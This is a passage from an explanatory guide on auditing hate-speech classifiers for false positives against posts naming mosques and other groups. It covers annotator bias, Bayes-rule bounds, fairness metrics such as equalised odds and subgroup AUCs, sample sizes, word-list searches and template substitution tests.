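Newer models have the same problem. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more harmless ones.

### Annotators' stereotypes and word embeddings

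Even with better sampling, the labels and the word embeddings could still cause errors. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) studied both in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, using a theory from social psychology in which people judge groups mainly by warmth, such as friendliness, and competence, such as intelligence.

The researchers first asked 857 American adults to rate the competence and warmth of eight groups, including Muslims, and to label 56 Gab posts about them. Each extra point for competence on an eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group. Perceived warmth made no clear difference. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

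The pattern was reversed among trained annotators. In a collection of 27,665 Gab posts, those mentioning groups stereotyped as more competent were less likely to be labelled as hate. The researchers suggest that training made these annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attacked those groups more often. A team therefore can't assume which way stereotypes will skew its labels.

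In the last experiment, the researchers trained each type of classifier on those labels 100 times, using a random 80% of the posts, and tested it on the rest. For every group word, they divided the false positives by all posts containing the word, including hateful ones, so this ratio differs from the false positive rate defined earlier. For BERT, the ratio averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for several words, including "bisexual".

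Extreme ratios, such as 1.00, may rest on very few posts when the word is rare. Each post would land in the test portion about 20 times in 100 runs, so the 13 predictions for "non-binary" probably all come from a single post.

The link with stereotypes uses all the group words and is more reliable. The researchers scored each word by how close its embedding was to lists of words for warmth and competence. Words with lower scores on either measure had more false positives in all three types of model, and the link was stronger for competence than for warmth with BERT. The results for missed hate were inconsistent. An earlier version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), reported only the BERT results.

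Stereotypes may not be the cause, because posts about groups stereotyped as less competent were also labeled hateful more often, and a classifier could learn that difference without relying on the embeddings. The findings are limited to one English-language collection and models of that time (BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, an older method). They are a reason to check current language models for the same pattern, but they can't be used to estimate its size in those models.

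The embeddings behind those stereotype scores came from English Wikipedia, so even a fairly neutral source can contain such associations. Vidgen and Yasseri's embeddings came from a much more hostile source. About 47,000 of the 77,000 party followers whose tweets they collected followed the British National Party or Britain First. These embeddings were about six percentage points more accurate than ready-made ones from two billion general tweets. That helps in studying the same circles, but the advantage comes from a close fit to how those people write.

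### Making the estimate before an audit

A team can start by counting how many posts in a random, unlabelled sample contain a listed word. This gives a good estimate of P(word), the share of all posts that contain one. Hateful posts are so rare on most platforms that the share is almost the same among harmless posts. The sample should include times when use of the word is likely to peak, such as Ramadan.

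P(word | hateful) is much harder to measure. Tonneau and colleagues found only 58 hateful tweets among 30,000 random English ones, and a team might find that just a handful of those concern Muslims. But the share can never exceed 100%, which gives an upper limit:

P(hateful | word) ≤ P(hateful) / P(word)

If 1% of posts are hateful and 6% contain a listed word, at most one in six posts with the word can be hateful, even if every hateful post contains it. With the 0.19% rate for English tweets, the limit is about 3%. For a rare name, dividing the share of posts that are hateful by the share that contain the name may give a number above 1, which sets no limit, so the team has to read a sample of posts containing the name.

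The rate of hate used for the prediction should match the classifier's task and the place where it will run. In *HateDay*, which also counts attacks on political groups, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful and 41% of those attacked a religion, mostly Islam, so about 0.7% of Indian tweets were religious hate. The annotators found no religious hate in the Kenyan sample, so the rate to use for the same list of mosques would be very different in the two countries.

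The training data need a check too. Wiegand and colleagues recommend ranking words by their association with the abusive label. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(word, abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

A positive value means that the word occurs in abusive posts more often than chance would predict. In a nearly random collection of tweets, the top words were insults and obscenities. If mosques, personal names or football commentators appear near the top instead, the collection method is probably the reason. Another recommended check is to test the classifier on a collection that other people built in a different way. The classifier trained on the football-heavy tweets scored 80 on its own collection and between 53 and 62 on the other five.

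### Where hostile posts dominate

The mosque count is defensible in the setting Vidgen and Yasseri built it for. They applied their classifier to 109,488 tweets that 45 far-right accounts posted in 2017. It labelled 36,963 as weakly Islamophobic and 14,895 as strongly Islamophobic, together 47%. The annotators then checked 100 tweets from each predicted class, and applying the error rates from that check to the full set lowers the total to about 44%.

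At that rate, a word with the invented ratio of 5 would indicate Islamophobia about 80% of the time. The association is real among these accounts, so a researcher measuring Islamophobia there has reason to use it. A mistake in that research slightly distorts a total but doesn't cause anyone's post to be removed.

With a ratio of 5, though, most posts containing the word are hateful only if more than one post in six is hateful overall. Even networks with a hostile reputation can fall short of that rate. In the Gab collection that Kennedy and colleagues used for training, about 8% of posts were hateful. On Parler, another network popular with the American right, *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) counted 3.7 million hateful messages out of 110 million, or about 3%. At those rates, 31% of Gab posts and 15% of Parler messages containing the word would be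 hateful.

The accounts under study must also resemble those that supplied the training tweets. In the check on the far-right tweets, the classifier caught an estimated 89% of Islamophobic tweets and wrongly flagged an estimated 14% of the others, so about one flag in six was a mistake. If both rates carried over to a platform where 1% of posts were Islamophobic, about 94% of flags would be mistakes. The 14% rate might well be lower on a general platform, where most posts don't mention Muslims, but it could be higher on posts by Muslims about their own mosques. We can't estimate the rate in either setting from the tweets of 45 far-right accounts.

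Comparisons over time also require that the meaning of a mention stays stable. Suppose a council approves a new mosque and far-right accounts share twice as many neutral news reports about it. A classifier that gives weight to mosque names could then show a rise in Islamophobia even if the number of hostile tweets had not changed. To study such a rise, researchers should label a fresh random sample from each period, before and after the decision, and correct the two totals separately.

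## Measuring false positives on real posts

To find out how many harmless posts a classifier will flag, a team has to run it on real posts and compare its output with people's labels. Word counts and Bayes' rule can show that a listed name is a weak sign of hate, but the number of harmless posts flagged also depends on the classifier's other features and its threshold.

### The audit in order

The team should first specify the decision it wants to judge, meaning the threshold and the action that follows. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, Google's free tool for scoring comments, on four collections of labelled texts. On one collection, ToxiGen, Perspective scored the hateful text higher in 83% of pairs of one hateful and one harmless text. At the threshold used in the test, however, it missed 75%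 of the hateful texts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have produced quite different error rates from the same scores, so the audit must use the platform's own threshold. If moderators review the flags, the team also has to decide whether it is judging the flag or the final decision.

The next step is to draw posts from the platform where the classifier will run. Perspective's false positive rate was 1% on ToxiGen, 3% on a collection of news-site comments, and 22% and 42% on two other collections. None of these is the right figure for another platform. The two lowest rates also make Perspective look better than it is, because for those collections the researchers kept only texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed the hardest cases.

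In their study of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues took a random sample for each language and a second sample in which tweets with more likes, replies and shares were more likely to be selected. A team could do the same to measure what share of harmless posts the classifier flags and how much of the audience for harmless posts it affects.

The team then finds the posts that mention the group. This is harder than it sounds and requires word lists, which have their own section below.

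People label the posts as hateful or harmless without seeing the classifier's output, since knowing that software flagged a post may lead them to look for a reason to agree. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on English tweets, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers hid two known hateful tweets in each batch of 2,500 and sent the batch back if an annotator missed one. This catches annotators who overlook hate but not those who label harmless tweets as hateful, so the lead author also reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. In an audit of a mosque list, it would make sense to hide some harmless posts too, such as a prayer notice and a news report about an arson attack.

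An audit can underestimate a classifier's false positive rate if annotators mislabel harmless posts as hateful. Suppose a classifier flags 43 of 430 harmless posts that name a mosque, or 10%. If annotators mistakenly label 20 of those 43 as hateful, the team will count only 23 false positives among 410 harmless posts, or 5.6%. Annotators should be able to mark a post as undecided, so that the team can calculate the rate twice, counting the undecided posts first as hateful and then as harmless.

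The last two steps are to compute the error rates for each group and to report how uncertain they are.

### Comparing groups at one threshold

The simplest comparison is the false positive rate gap:

gap = P(flagged | harmless, names a mosque) − P(flagged | harmless, names no mosque)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a stricter condition called equalised odds. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the classifier flags a post, Y = 1 that the post is hateful and A = 1 that it mentions the group. Equalised odds holds if

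P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the condition requires equal false positive rates. With y = 1, it requires equal false negative rates, meaning the classifier must catch the same share of hateful posts in both groups. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to cases that deserve the favourable outcome, such as people who would repay a loan. In moderation the favourable outcome is staying online, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

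Equalised odds allows the classifier to flag more posts about one group if more of them are hateful. But a classifier that wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts about every group can still satisfy it. The share of flags that are mistaken can also differ widely between groups. With the error rates from the earlier 1,000-post example, 36% of flags are mistaken for a group where 10% of posts are hateful, compared with 86% for a group where 1% are.

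Any of these comparisons can miss a gap if the groups are too broad. Suppose 3% of harmless posts are about Muslims, and 15% of those name a mosque. The classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless posts that name a mosque and 5% of other harmless posts.

| Harmless posts | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| All | 5.1% |
| About Muslims | 8.8% |
| About Muslims, no mosque named | 5% |
| About Muslims, mosque named | 30% |

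The overall rate shows almost no sign of a problem, and even the rate for posts about Muslims is less than a third of the rate for posts that name a mosque. An audit of a mosque list therefore needs the last two rows. Comparing them also helps separate the effect of naming a mosque from the effect of discussing Muslims.

But even a large gap in those rows does not prove that the mosque list is the cause. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only the classifier's output, the true label and the group, not the features. They prove that systems that work differently inside can produce identical statistics. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that if posts about one group include more borderline cases, the error rates for that group will be higher for that reason alone. For example, posts that name mosques might well include more news reports of violence. Swapping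 words or removing the feature tests the cause more directly.

### Comparing the scores themselves

A platform may change its threshold after the audit, or use scores to rank posts for moderators. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, proposed five measures that don't depend on a threshold. These measures compare posts that mention a group with all other posts, called the background.

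Three of the measures use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the hateful post always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The other two measures, the average equality gaps (AEGs), compare posts that mention the group with background posts, one among hateful posts and the other among harmless posts. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means that neither set tends to score higher. In the formulas, H is the score of a random hateful post and N is the score of a random harmless post. The subscript g marks posts that mention the group, and b marks the background.

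| Measure | Formula | Problem it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(H_g > N_g) | Hateful and harmless posts about the group get mixed up |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(H_b > N_g) | Harmless posts about the group score above hateful background posts |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(H_g > N_b) | Hateful posts about the group score below harmless background posts |
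| Negative AEG | 1/2 − P(N_b > N_g) | Harmless posts about the group score higher or lower than other harmless posts |
| Positive AEG | 1/2 − P(H_b > H_g) | Hateful posts about the group score higher or lower than other hateful posts |

The BPSN AUC and the negative AEG are the most useful measures for false positives. But a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose every hateful post scores above 0.8, harmless posts that name a mosque score between 0.55 and 0.65, and all other harmless posts score below 0.3. All three AUCs are 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags every harmless post that names a mosque and no other harmless post.

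The negative AEG does detect this, since it reaches its maximum of 0.5. But it would still be 0.5 if the platform raised the threshold to 0.7, where the classifier makes no mistakes. An AEG can also be 0 when the group's scores are much more spread out than the background's, even if the group's highest scores cross the threshold. In one such simulated case, Borkan and colleagues found that none of the five measures showed a problem. So a team should report the five measures alongside the false positive rate at the actual threshold.

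Borkan and colleagues also found that results can depend on the length of the posts. They compared an early version of Perspective with a later one trained to reduce bias around identity terms. The later version did better for most groups on most measures when comments were under 100 characters, but there was much less change across comments of all lengths. Prayer notices tend to be short, so an audit of a mosque list should report short posts separately.

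### A worked example with 300 tweets

The 14% false positive rate given earlier for Vidgen and Yasseri's classifier comes from 100 far-right tweets per predicted class, which the annotators labelled blind. The last row of the table gives the number of tweets per predicted class in the full set.

| Annotators' label | Predicted neutral | Predicted weak | Predicted strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
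| Neutral | 91 | 22 | 4 | 117 |
| Weak Islamophobia | 8 | 68 | 23 | 99 |
| Strong Islamophobia | 1 | 10 | 73 | 84 |
| Tweets in the full set | 57,630 | 36,963 | 14,895 | 109,488 |

If both Islamophobic classes count as flags, the classifier flagged 26 of the 117 neutral tweets, or 22%. That figure is too high for the full set. Two thirds of the sample came from the flagged classes, but they make up only 47% of all the tweets. To correct for this, one multiplies the share of neutral tweets in each column by the size of that class:

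(0.22 × 36,963 + 0.04 × 14,895) / (0.91 × 57,630 + 0.22 × 36,963 + 0.04 × 14,895) = 8,728 / 61,171 ≈ 14%

This estimate rests on 300 tweets, so its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 19%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the labels. The same annotators had also labelled the training data, using the same guidelines, so any bias the classifier learned from their labels would not count as an error here.

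The false positive rate also depends on which tweets a platform acts on and which its rules allow. If it acted only on tweets predicted to be strongly Islamophobic, it would wrongly flag about 1% of the neutral tweets. If its rules also allowed weakly Islamophobic tweets, any of those predicted to be strongly Islamophobic would be mistakes too, and it would wrongly flag about 4% of all permitted tweets.

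"Neutral" in the table means only that a tweet is not Islamophobic. Vidgen and Yasseri note that many of these tweets express hatred of other groups, such as immigrants, while some discuss Muslims or Islamic practices without negativity. Under a general hate-speech policy, a flag on a tweet attacking immigrants might be correct, even if the reason for it is wrong. Only some of the errors in the 14% therefore matter to a mosque's congregation.

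The table doesn't separate neutral tweets that mention a mosque from those that don't, so it can't show whether the mosque count caused any of the 26 errors. To test this, someone would have to compare the false positive rates for three kinds of neutral tweet: those that mention a mosque, those that discuss Muslims without mentioning one, and those about something else. Each rate would need the same weighting by predicted class.

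The 300 tweets are probably too few for this. If 6% of the neutral tweets mentioned a mosque, that would be about seven tweets. If the classifier flagged three of them, the 95% interval for the false positive rate, before any weighting, would run from about 16% to 75%.

### How many posts to label

The number of posts needed depends mainly on the size of the gap the team wants to detect. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of harmless posts in each is

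n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to the usual 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none and 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Harmless posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |
| 5% and 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 30% | about 33 |

The formula is rough for small samples, but it shows that an afternoon of labelling could reveal a severe problem with a mosque list. A modest problem takes much more work to detect. If 0.5% of posts name a mosque, a random sample would need about 86,000 posts to include the 430 needed, so teams search for posts that name a mosque instead. Posts for the comparison group are easy to find, and making that group very large reduces the number of mosque posts needed from 430 to about 280.

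These figures hold only if the posts are independent. They won't be if a few mosques' accounts supply most of them, because a classifier that flags one Friday prayer notice will probably flag next week's. If each account supplies m posts and the errors on posts from the same account have a correlation of r, the required number of posts is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten posts per account and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 430 posts become about 1,590. It's better to take one or two posts from each of many accounts.

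The report should give an interval for the gap between the two false positive rates, because the separate intervals for the rates can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero. Suppose the classifier flags 43 of 430 harmless posts that name a mosque and 22 of 430 other harmless posts. The 95% interval for the gap is 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although the separate intervals, 7.5% to 13.2% and 3.4% to 7.6%, overlap slightly.

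Comparing false negative rates, the other half of equalised odds, requires labelling far more posts because hateful posts are so rare. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 hateful posts per group. At the 0.19% rate that Tonneau and colleagues measured for English, a random sample would need about 150,000 tweets to include 290 hateful ones, even if all of them attacked the same group. A team that can't label that many might search for likely hateful posts instead, but should then state that its false negative rates apply only to the kinds of hate it searched for.

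### The auditors' own word lists

Auditors usually find posts about a group by searching for words, so an audit of one word list may depend on another with similar faults. If the auditors reuse the classifier's own list of mosques, their sample will contain no posts about unlisted mosques, including threats against them, and the false negative rate will probably look too low.

Searching only for identity terms can hide the problem completely. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless posts, of which 200 contain "Muslim" or "Islam" and another 100 name a mosque without using either word. The classifier wrongly flags 30% of those 100 posts and 5% of the rest. An auditor who searches for the two identity terms will find a false positive rate of 5.0% for posts about Muslims and 5.3% for all others. The classifier seems to treat posts about Muslims slightly better because the 100 posts that name a mosque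 are in the comparison group.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021), from the consultancy PwC, identified religion in two different ways in *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*. To test whether the classifier's word embeddings linked religions with positive or negative words, they used a list of 18 words for Islam that included "mosque", "imam" and "Ramadan", along with "veil", "sultan" and "turban". To find tweets that mentioned a religion, they used named entity recognition and kept only the label for nationalities and religious or political groups. That label covers "Muslims" but not the name of a building, so this method could easily miss an announcement from Elm Road Mosque.

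The list of 18 words would have found that announcement through the word "mosque", but would have missed one that said "masjid" instead. It would also have picked up posts about brides' veils and Sikhs' turbans. By the researchers' measure, only 0.12% of the training tweets mentioned Islam, or about 41 of 34,220. At the same rate, the 3,803 test tweets would include about five. Singh and colleagues compared results on real tweets only for gender and used constructed sentences for religion.

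A much longer list doesn't necessarily solve this. Only 355 of the 15,123 terms in Klu and Sethi's lexicon concern religion. In a related task, they told annotators labelling identity words not to mark places of worship, such as "Mosque", or personal names, such as "Abdul". They leave associated words such as "temple" to future work. These choices are reasonable for a lexicon of identity terms, but they exclude what a mosque gazetteer contains.

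Klu and Sethi also compared their tool with human labels on comments from news sites. When it matched every form of every term, it missed 804 mentions of religion and wrongly reported 206. For race, nationality and ethnicity, it missed 27 and wrongly reported 4,523. The same lexicon can therefore miss many relevant posts for one characteristic and include many irrelevant ones for another.

Auditors can also use the data to find the words. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines and scored them with Perspective. For each country, they found the words more common in high-scoring tweets than in the rest, then kept those that were unusually common in that country's high-scoring tweets compared with the other countries'. The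 resulting lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India, and the lists for India and Pakistan both included "muslims".

A word can appear on such a list because it is offensive, because it often occurs near insults, or because the classifier wrongly treats it as offensive. The researchers grouped the words by how they changed the scores of fixed sentences, then asked people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group that included "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than a group that barely changed the scores. Nigerian raters found the corresponding Nigerian group more offensive than the low-effect group, so an outsider's guess would have been less reliable there.

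The method can find words that nobody thought to list, but it is poorly suited to rare names. Ghosh and colleagues removed hashtags, which would have excluded #AlAqsa, and analysed single words, which splits "Elm Road Mosque" into three. They later trained their own classifier and applied Borkan and colleagues' measures to 120 of the words, each of which occurred in at least ten toxic and ten non-toxic comments. The average BPSN AUC was 0.88 and the average BNSP AUC was 0.98, which suggests that harmless comments with these words were more likely to score too high than toxic ones were to score too low. But ten comments are too few to judge any one word, since finding no false positives among ten harmless comments is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. Ghosh and colleagues warn that failing to find bias with their method doesn't prove there is none.

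Borkan and colleagues relied much less on word lists by asking crowd workers which groups a comment referred to. The workers could recognise "people who do not believe in any god" as a reference to atheists. They labelled 450,000 comments, though the researchers had used models to preselect some of these to ensure enough references to identity.

A team with a smaller budget can combine several searches and then check what they missed. It might search for identity terms, words such as "mosque" and "masjid", and names from local Muslim organisations, and record which search found each post. It should then read a random sample of the posts that no search found. Suppose the searches find 20,000 posts about Muslims among a million, and a reader finds ten more in a random sample of 2,000 from the remaining 980,000. That implies about 4,900 missed posts, so the searches found roughly 80% of the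 posts about Muslims, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88%. If the missed posts differ from the others, for example because they use only a mosque's local nickname, the team should search for more like them before it calculates the gap.

### Who can run such an audit

Singh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assessment. In a first-party assessment, a team from the same organisation checks a system it did not build. An outside contractor carries out a second-party assessment, and someone independent of both the organisation and its customers carries out a third-party one. Their own assessment has "independent" in its title but was first-party, because another PwC team had built the classifier.

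A platform's staff have the posts, scores, thresholds and word lists, while outsiders usually have much less. Hartmann and colleagues could send texts to the five services and read the scores, but had no access to the training data or internal workings. They also had to rely on public text collections, because the services' customers hold the real posts.

Tonneau and colleagues could sample a full day of Twitter because the company still gave academics broad access in 2022, though that access has since shrunk. They published their labels and the tweets' IDs, but Twitter's terms prevent them from sharing the text, so anyone who wants to reread the tweets needs access to the platform.

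Even with that sample, they could not measure Twitter's own false positive rate. Five months later they checked which tweets were still online, but Twitter's data did not show whether the company or the user had deleted a missing tweet. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets, which suggests that most disappearances had little to do with hate-speech rules. The disappearance of a harmless tweet about a mosque is therefore weak evidence of a moderation mistake.

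Platforms are in the best position to do this work, but they may not choose to. After the Al-Aqsa hashtag error, BSR recommended that Meta find a way to track the prevalence of content that attacks particular groups, such as antisemitic, Islamophobic and homophobic content. Meta agreed in 2022 to assess whether this was feasible. Meta (2025) reported in its final update, published in December, that it would take no further action. It cited limited resources and said that wider policy changes took precedence over "granular assessments for specific protected characteristics".

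The recommendation was about measuring the amount of hate, not the number of harmless posts that Meta wrongly removes. But both measurements need a representative sample of posts, labeled for hatefulness and for the group each post is about, and this sample is the most expensive part of both. Meta may have such data for internal use, though the update doesn't mention any.

Meta completed 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. One of them should help with labelling. Since November 2024, a system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. But Meta stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties in what it describes as the limited cases where it doesn't already do so. Without a specific reason, someone whose post about a mosque is removed can report the removal to an outside auditor but can't tell whether the mosque's name contributed to it.

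## Swapping names, places and group words in fixed sentences

In a substitution test, the tester replaces only the name, place or group word in a sentence and records how the classifier's output changes. Keeping the rest of the sentence fixed removes the other differences between, for example, posts that name a mosque and posts that don't.

The tester chooses sentences and marks a slot in each, as in "The car park at [place] is full." The replacements should differ only in the group, like a mosque and a church in the same town. The classifier scores every version, and the tester compares the scores and the decisions at the platform's threshold.

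The table below applies this to the toy classifier, which adds 1.5 for each listed mosque name and 1.8 for each violent verb. Its list includes Elm Road Mosque but not Mill Lane Mosque.

| Sentence | Elm Road Mosque | Mill Lane Mosque | Mill Lane Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car park at … is full | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Police say someone tried to burn … last night | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Someone should burn … to the ground | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

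The listed name, Elm Road Mosque, raises all three scores, but at a threshold of 0.5 it changes the decision only for the news report and the threat. With that name, the classifier wrongly flags the news report and correctly flags the threat. It misses the same threat against Mill Lane Mosque and the church. Those two buildings get identical scores, so the higher scores for Elm Road Mosque come from the list rather than the word "mosque".

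Comparing only decisions would miss the effect on the car park notice, which might cross the threshold in a slightly longer post. Comparing only scores isn't enough either, because a gap between two scores changes a decision only if the threshold falls between them. For example, Hartmann and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores of the commercial services they tested and got 0.42 for "Being Muslim is fun" and 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". In the same illustration, "Being Asian is fun" scored lower than "Being White is fun", at 0.21 against 0.33, so the group words for minorities did not all raise scores.

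### Invented sentences with group words

Template tests of toxicity classifiers go back to *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit. The paper describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

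The researchers wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]", and filled them with 51 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. HateCheck, which researchers have also used to test language models, relies on constructed sentences too.

To summarise the results, Dixon and colleagues compared the error rates for each term t with the rates for the whole test set:

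False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and the sums run over all terms. If three terms have false positive rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, and the overall rate is 20%, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Rates of 30%, 30% and 0% also give 0.4, although the classifier now flags the third term too rarely instead of too often. The sum also grows with the number of terms. A team should therefore publish the rate for each term as well.

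The published false positive sum for the original classifier is 74.13. A single run can't produce a sum that large, because it adds up only 51 differences of at most 1 each. The researchers trained the classifier ten times, so 74.13 is probably the total for all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

They also proposed the pinned AUC, a measure that needs no threshold. To calculate it, they mix comments containing the term with an equal number drawn from all comments, then compute the AUC of the mixture. In their simulated example, the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments with an AUC of 0.93 within each of three groups. But it gives all comments containing the word "short" higher scores, and the pinned AUC is 0.79 for that word, compared with 0.84 for the other two.

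Whether a biased score harms anyone depends on how the platform uses it. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay people on the platform. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Nine classifiers in three languages

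The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) extended the template approach to English, German and Italian. Most commercial classifiers are closed to outside testers, so the agency built three of its own for each language. The simplest used logistic regression on the words in a post, ignoring their order. Another combined ready-made word embeddings with a neural network, and the most advanced was a fine-tuned language model related to BERT.

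The training data were about 92,000 English tweets, 42,000 German tweets and 40,000 Italian posts from Facebook and Twitter. People had labelled each one as offensive or not offensive. Offensive language is a broader category than hate speech.

The agency used nine templates with different verbs and adjectives, including "I am […]", "I love all […]" and "I hate all […]". Its staff judged about half of the resulting sentences offensive. The templates produced over 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages, where many group words have masculine and feminine forms. Each sentence went through three classifiers, which gave more than 110,000 predictions.

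In English, the average false positive rate across the three classifiers was 60% for terms linked to Muslims, 51% for "gay" and 38% for "Jew". For most other groups, including Christians and Buddhists, it was very low. But the classifiers missed only about 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, compared with about half for most other groups. The false positive rates for the other groups are low partly because the classifiers flag fewer sentences about them, offensive or not.

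The German and Italian classifiers had high false positive rates for partly different words. In German, "refugee" had the highest average rate, and the language model flagged nearly every sentence containing it. The rates for "Muslim", "foreigner" and "Roma" were at least one in three. In Italian, the average rates for terms linked to Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians ranged from 66% to 85%.

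The classifiers differed widely on one harmless template, "I am […]". The table gives the average predicted probability that the completed sentence is offensive, with the lowest and highest values from the three classifiers in brackets. The German and Italian figures are for the masculine forms.

| Group word | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% (2–23) | 18% (2–48) | 30% (1–46) |
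| Christian | 5% (2–9) | 21% (1–48) | 34% (0–59) |
| Jewish | 33% (5–86) | 18% (1–49) | 67% (17–95) |
| Muslim | 72% (28–94) | 23% (5–49) | 78% (46–94) |

The feminine Italian word for a Muslim averaged 90%, so testing only the masculine form would have understated the problem. "Christian" may have a low score in English partly because it is also a first name.

These differences don't come only from the training posts. The bias in English was strongest in the simplest classifier, which learned about words only from those posts. It was weaker for most groups in the classifiers that used embeddings or a language model, but the false positive rate for "Jew" was higher with embeddings. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights concludes that the embeddings already contained some of this bias. That is plausible, but the classifier with embeddings also used a different learning method, so the comparison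 doesn't isolate their effect.

The classifiers' scores also depended more on single words than on meaning. The agency compared "I think that all […] should be killed" with "I hate if someone thinks that all […] should be killed". In English, the sentence objecting to the killing scored higher, probably because it contains "hate". The Italian language model rated these sentences as almost certainly offensive when they mentioned Africans and almost certainly inoffensive when they mentioned Europeans.

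The three classifiers were right 93% to 94% of the time on ordinary English tweets held back from training, but only 70% to 76% of the time on the invented sentences. These results therefore do not mean that a platform would wrongly flag 60% of harmless posts about Muslims. The agency attributes the drop in accuracy to differences between the templates and the training posts. It also warns that its results may not carry over to classifiers built in other ways, and that human reviewers may correct some mistakes.

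The 110,000 predictions also come from only nine templates, which limits how varied the evidence is. The German classifier with embeddings deserves little weight in any case, because it was right on only 48% of held-back tweets and its results changed considerably when the agency retrained it. The English findings are more reliable, because the same three groups had high false positive rates in all three classifiers.

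The test covered words for groups, not personal or building names, so it can't show how a list of mosque names would affect a classifier. It does indicate one risk of relying on group words. The agency notes that flagging nearly every post with "Muslim" may be acceptable if trained people review each one, but the classifier could still miss attacks that refer to Muslims indirectly.

### Names in real comments

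Templates give the tester complete control and can cover groups that real posts rarely mention, but small changes in wording can alter the result. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write test sentences for classifiers that label text as positive or negative. One sentence about a man or woman who "immersed himself/herself in coding" revealed no difference by gender, but a version that began "Immersed in coding, he/she" revealed one. Testing real posts avoids relying on a few invented phrasings, although the tester still has to find a term to swap in each post.

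In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit and Facebook pages, and replaced "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. They used comments with pronouns because searching for comments that already contained names would have tied the sample to the topics people associate with those names. They then scored every version with a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier.

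They defined four measures. In the formulas, f(x) is the classifier's score for the original sentence x, and f(xₙ) is its score for the same sentence with name n in the slot. F is the set of original sentences that the classifier flags, and Fₙ is the set it flags with name n in the slot.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Score sensitivity, for one name | average over sentences of f(xₙ) − f(x) | Whether the name raises or lowers scores |
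| Score deviation | average over sentences of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names | How much scores typically vary between names |
| Score range | average over sentences of max f(xₙ) − min f(xₙ) | The gap between the highest and lowest name |
| Label distance | average over names of 1 − \|F ∩ Fₙ\| / \|F ∪ Fₙ\| | How much the set of flagged sentences changes |

An invented case with two names shows how they work.

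| Sentence | "He" | "Oliver" | "Yusuf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| … parked across my drive again | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
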